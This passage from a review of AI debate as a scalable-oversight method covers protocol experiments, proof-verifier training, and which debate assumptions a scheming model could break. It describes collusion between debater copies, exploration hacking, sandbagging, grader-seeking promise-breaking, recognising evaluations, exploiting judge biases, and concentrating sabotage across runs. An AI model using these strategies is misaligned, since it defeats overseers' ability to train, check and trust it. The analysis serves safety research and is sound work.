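All these debates are simpler than the protocols that the theorems cover, because nobody splits a claim into subclaims until a single step is left. Guan and Hou tried to train models with the full prover–estimator protocol, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims and no longer has to find the flaw. They used questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge and voted several times on the subclaim left at the end.

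Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds and updated Bob every round but Alice only every fifth, so Alice had at most 20 updates. Alice was not instructed to lie, though the answer under debate could be wrong.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his errors fluctuated without a clear trend. Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero. In a transcript from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob put every probability near 50% even though he had access to the story. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

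Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting Bob's weaknesses or conveying no information. Their measurements support only the second description. The statistic tracking how far Alice had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so Alice had hardly changed and had not learned to exploit Bob.

The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem. In the theorem, Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, so he loses if his probabilities for the subclaims contradict his earlier estimate for the whole claim. Guan and Hou instead trained him to minimise the *Brier score*, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0). This scores each subclaim separately and doesn't directly penalise contradictions. They also tried to meet the theorem's stability condition by having the judge vote several times. But stability is about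 how strongly a conclusion depends on its subclaims, which repeated votes on the last claim can't change.

The paper describes the failure as structural and not merely a matter of scale, but it also lists small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. The experiment's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The theorem guarantees only that a good enough Bob exists, so a failure to train him doesn't contradict it. The experiment does show that the protocol's rewards alone don't teach a small model to split claims sensibly. Since Alice never learned to build an obfuscated argument, the experiment provides no evidence on whether the protocol would defeat one.

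### Critics for mathematical proofs

Training a critic has worked much better for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where experts can supply reliable judgements to start from. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's.

This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the increase may reflect reports that earn higher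 ratings without being better.

The verifier's scores then served to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. Its reward, apart from a check on the format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}.$$

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 when its output acknowledges the fatal flaw and describes it accurately, and 0 when its output calls the proof perfect. This encourages the model to disclose mistakes that the verifier can find. But a false proof that gets past both the verifier and the meta-verifier receives the full reward of 1, the same as a correct proof.

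Experts confirmed the best results. The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it solved a problem completely, its proof passed all 64 of its own checks. On the other problems, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier could recognise honest mistakes on these problems.

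No model in this system had the task of defending a false proof, so the results don't show how the verifier would fare against a prover that tried to deceive it. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier, and counted a proof as correct if none of the checks found a genuine problem. A false proof that passed every check would have entered the training data as an example of a correct one, which could have made the verifier easier to fool. *ProofVerifier* (2026) gives verifiers more varied mistakes to learn from by varying the sources of problems, the ways of generating proofs and the models that write them. Training against a sneaky prover, as Kirchner and colleagues did, would be harder here because it requires a program that can tell when the prover's answer is wrong. For proofs, there is often no such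 program unless someone first translates them into a formal language like Lean.

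## Which assumptions could a scheming model break?

A sneaky prover tries to win the game its trainers set up, but a scheming model may care more about a goal outside the game and be willing to lose debates or play them badly to achieve it. The soundness theorems already allow a dishonest prover any strategy within the rules, so a more ingenious lie doesn't help where their conditions hold. A schemer would do better to undermine those conditions, such as an honest opponent, successful training or a judge who makes only random mistakes.

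### Two dishonest debaters

No debate theorem covers a debate in which both sides are dishonest, because Bob can then let a false claim through on purpose. Alice and Bob are often copies of one model, so if Alice is a schemer, Bob probably is too.

The best reply to the worry that two copies of a model will collude is that the rewards set them against each other. Suppose the copies, Alice and Bob, debate, and the winner earns 1 while the loser loses 1. If Bob keeps quiet about Alice's lie, he gets −1 instead of 1. Alice could offer to keep quiet about his lie in a later debate, but if training scores each debate separately, it still penalises his silence in this one. Whenever Bob breaks the agreement, training makes him more likely to break it again. This works even if neither copy is honest, as long as each gains by exposing the other.

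Giving the debaters opposite rewards doesn't guarantee that they have opposite aims. Suppose both copies of the model want people to believe that a flawed safety test is sound, and care more about this than about winning. Bob, the debater who should expose the flaw, then has a reason to keep quiet. Training discourages his silence only if he sometimes exposes the flaw anyway and the judge believes him. Exposing it earns him no reward if the judge can't recognise the flaw, or if training has ended.

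A developer could make collusion less likely by using an unrelated model as Bob. But prover–estimator debate needs Bob to have Alice's knowledge, and an unrelated model may miss more of her lies.

### Refutations that never occur

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that occurs and earns a reward, so it can't strengthen a reply that the model never tries. Suppose Bob knows how to refute a certain kind of lie but does so in only one debate in a million. In 100,000 such debates, there is a 90% chance that the refutation never occurs. The rewards level off, and the training run looks as it would if no refutation existed. A model is *exploration hacking* if it deliberately avoids behaviour that would earn a reward so that training won't reinforce that behaviour.

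Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively and then tried to train the missing abilities back in. The models resisted this training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones. Because the researchers built in this resistance, the experiment shows that the strategy can work but not that models adopt it on their own. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they knew enough about their training. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their environment than when the researchers supplied it directly.

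Even a cooperative model may struggle to find the best strategy, because a debater chooses among an astronomical number of possible messages. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures learning by *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed message would have earned over $T$ rounds than the player did. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret per round low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

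Suppose a message is 300 bits long, so that there are $N = 2^{300}$ possible messages. One might expect a player to learn quickly if it can always look up the exact best reply to everything its opponent has done so far. But a player who simply follows this advice is predictable. If Alice wins whenever two coins match, and Bob can calculate her next move, he beats her every time. In general, no efficient method that relies on exact best replies can guarantee a regret below the order of $\sqrt N$, which is about $10^{45}$ here. If the player instead looks up the best reply to a slightly noisy version of the record, its regret falls to the order of

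$$\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

With the hidden constant set to one, the average regret per round then drops below 1% after about two million rounds.

The researchers also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. The judge picked the right answer more often with the noise, but the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the experiment involved no training.

The theorem counts the search for the best reply as a single step, however long it takes, and assumes that the player carries it out. A model that leaves certain refutations out of its search may have high regret, but nobody can tell this from its rewards, because regret also depends on the reward it would have received for a message it never sent.

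*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, the earlier training had probably already found Bob's best replies. But the same thing would happen if Bob were withholding a refutation. Another idea is to take many samples from a weaker, trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower limit on what the stronger model should have found. This exposes a model that is withholding arguments, unless the weaker model can't find any of them.

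Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. They are still optimistic, partly because the problem is well defined. If the reward is mostly trustworthy, a developer only has to show that the model can't get much more reward than it does, whatever its reasons for playing well. The developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming.

### What motives training produces

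*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives some evidence on whether trained models would give up reward to protect each other. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

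| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Before the fine-tuning, it had also broken the promise about 87% of the time. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, while their responses to disagreements between other parties changed little.

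This result supports the argument that zero-sum rewards prevent collusion, because a Bob who pursues reward will betray Alice whenever betrayal is rewarded, even if he shares her other aims. But he will also make false objections if the judge rewards them, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues did. Being rewarded for false objections in training may make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

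The measurement can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer, which collects reward to avoid modification and pursue other aims later. As long as both believe a grader is present, they do what they think it rewards. They may behave differently when it is absent, and the schemer would no longer have a reason to play honestly.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audits, where readings of the model's internal activity suggested that in 43% of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for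 Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Such suspicion matters for any guarantee that relies on occasional checks. In the earlier example, checking one report in four was enough to make honesty the contractor's better choice. Suppose the contractor can recognise nine out of ten checks in advance and never mistakes an ordinary report for a check. Then only about 3% of the reports that seem safe to falsify are checked, and falsifying one of them is worth 0.84 to the contractor on average, instead of −0.25.

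The 96% was measured only in tests, so it doesn't show that models can tell tests from real use. A model that suspects a test everywhere would have reason to behave well everywhere. A developer can also remove the difference between checked and unchecked answers by holding a debate about every answer, as Buhl and colleagues propose for deployment. A schemer would then gain nothing from recognising a check, and would have to look for lies that the debate doesn't expose.

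### Copies that follow the same plan

Cross-examination assumes that copies of a debater answer independently, but they may all follow the same hidden plan. This does limited damage because the theorem already allows Alice to choose her plan in advance. If every copy of Alice answers from the same false transcript, the transcript still contains an error, and an honest Bob can find it.

Alice gains an advantage only if one of her copies learns what the others were asked, for instance from the wording of a question. Developers can defend against this by controlling everything a copy sees, but that doesn't stop Alice's copies from following a plan they share with Bob's, so collusion is still a problem.

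Independence matters even more if developers rely on repetition. Buhl and colleagues imagine a model that writes research papers and a second version of it, trained as a checker, that debates each paper several times. Developers use a paper only if it passes every debate. If each of ten debates has a 10% chance of missing a false claim, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if the checker always misses a certain 1% of false claims, repeating the debate won't catch them, and at least one in a hundred false claims will pass.

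Such blind spots can arise without scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes ten papers by an AI model, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong at once. Models that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and so are human reviewers who share a bias. The paper argues that existing debate protocols are unsuitable for such overall assessments because they have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain evidence when the pieces depend on one another.

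### Mistakes that people make every time

Training teaches debaters to seek out the judge's systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out over many debates as random ones tend to. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. Alice can exploit this because she writes the subclaims and picks the one to pursue, and Steiner thought Bob had no defence. Irving replied that such a bias already spoils the full computation that debate is meant to imitate. He gave the example of safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

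Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial remedy. Let $H$ be human judgement and $\mu$ a distribution of questions. Suppose people are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[H(x)\text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon.$$

Bob may then reject human answers and replace them with whatever he likes on a set of questions with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on such a set. An argument that relies on a rare human blind spot fails because Bob can reject the answers it depends on.

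Bob can't list all the questions he would reject, because the list would be far too long, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate, asking it about one question at a time, and resetting it after each. The judge tests Cliff on questions drawn from $\mu$ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which might be very hard.

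The remedy also depends on the choice of $\mu$. Suppose people are wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they normally face. If the debaters learn to end every debate on a question that people get wrong, the judge is always wrong. Taking $\mu$ to be the questions on which debates end would avoid this mismatch, but it would require assuming that people are nearly always right about questions that trained debaters picked for them. Irving acknowledges that the bound on human error remains an assumption with either choice.

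A commenter on the post raised the opposite worry, that Bob could use his new power to defeat honest arguments too. Suppose Alice's case rests on 20 judgements about one contract. Those 20 make up far less than a thousandth of all the questions that people normally answer, so Bob can reject them all, and Alice loses even if she is right. The commenter also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ on questions whose right answers nobody knows. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the protocol is still useful, which may be smaller than safety requires.

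In practice the judge may itself be a model. Buhl and colleagues plan to use one that predicts human verdicts. Both its predictions and the human verdicts must be free of large systematic errors. The judge model might also be scheming, perhaps together with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues hope to show through tests that it lacks the abilities needed to scheme, but concede that this argument may fail for sufficiently capable judges.

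### Five thousand errors in a million

A model with an average error rate of 0.5% may give 5,000 wrong answers in a million. If the errors are accidents, most of them may be harmless, but a scheming model could choose which answers to get wrong.

Buhl and colleagues address this by restricting where the model works. They describe a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for a model that does AI research inside a company. The model runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for, say, twelve hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

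1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the model is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. The error rate stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ during deployment, because the developers keep debating the model's answers and actions and retraining it.
4. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ can't lead to an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

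Exploration hacking threatens the first claim, and systematic human error threatens the second. The third and fourth require a *low-stakes* setting, a concept that Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if the damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Developers can then correct a bad tendency before it does serious harm. A setting where a single answer could cause a disaster is not low-stakes.

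To support the fourth claim, the developers estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and show that the model can't take that many in one run. Suppose sabotage takes 200 bad actions and each run has 10,000 actions. At an error rate of 0.5%, the model takes 50 bad actions per run on average. If these were spread at random, a run would almost never contain 200. But a scheming model could keep the same 0.5% average over 100 runs by taking 200 bad actions in each of 25 runs and none in the other 75.

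Resetting the data centre erases the model's memory but not its weights, so a model could still sabotage all work on one rare topic and do everything else well, without remembering earlier runs. Buhl and colleagues recognise that copies might coordinate in this way because they are the same system, or might interfere with the reset. Their argument requires the limit on errors to hold within each run, and a limit on the average over many runs doesn't guarantee that.

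Continued training makes this harder for the schemer. If a debate exposes the sabotage on the rare topic, retraining penalises it, leaving only errors that the debates can't catch. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that each of these has the worst possible effect. The case then depends on how many such errors the sabotage requires. They expect that a false paper would have to get past the checker's repeated debates, which should be difficult. But if one subtle mistake in a safety test is enough for sabotage, even a very low error rate is too high.

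It is also unclear whether the remaining errors would be mostly minor. Buhl and colleagues think people are plausibly less likely to miss severe errors. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, point out that training a model to win human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, which needn't be minor. Both may be right, since people can easily notice serious errors in ordinary work but still miss the ones that remain after training has selected against those they would notice.

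Under Li and colleagues' worst-case protocol, a schemer would gain nothing by lying only on the questions that matter most. But that protocol, too, relies on an honest Bob and a sound judge.

Buhl and colleagues don't consider their safety case strong with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope developers could use early systems, under careful restrictions, to do the alignment research that later ones require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate proposal partly meets this criticism, since it covers both training and deployment, but it examines only one of its three threats, sabotaged research, in detail.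 The other two are malicious code and the model's escape from the data centre.

All these guarantees concern whether the judge accepts false claims, but a debater can be correct and still influence the judge in other ways. Buhl and colleagues note that a paper with no false claims may still mislead its readers. Debating the model's actions while it prepares the paper would reduce this risk somewhat, but they think other methods may be needed to catch choices that are harmful only in combination.
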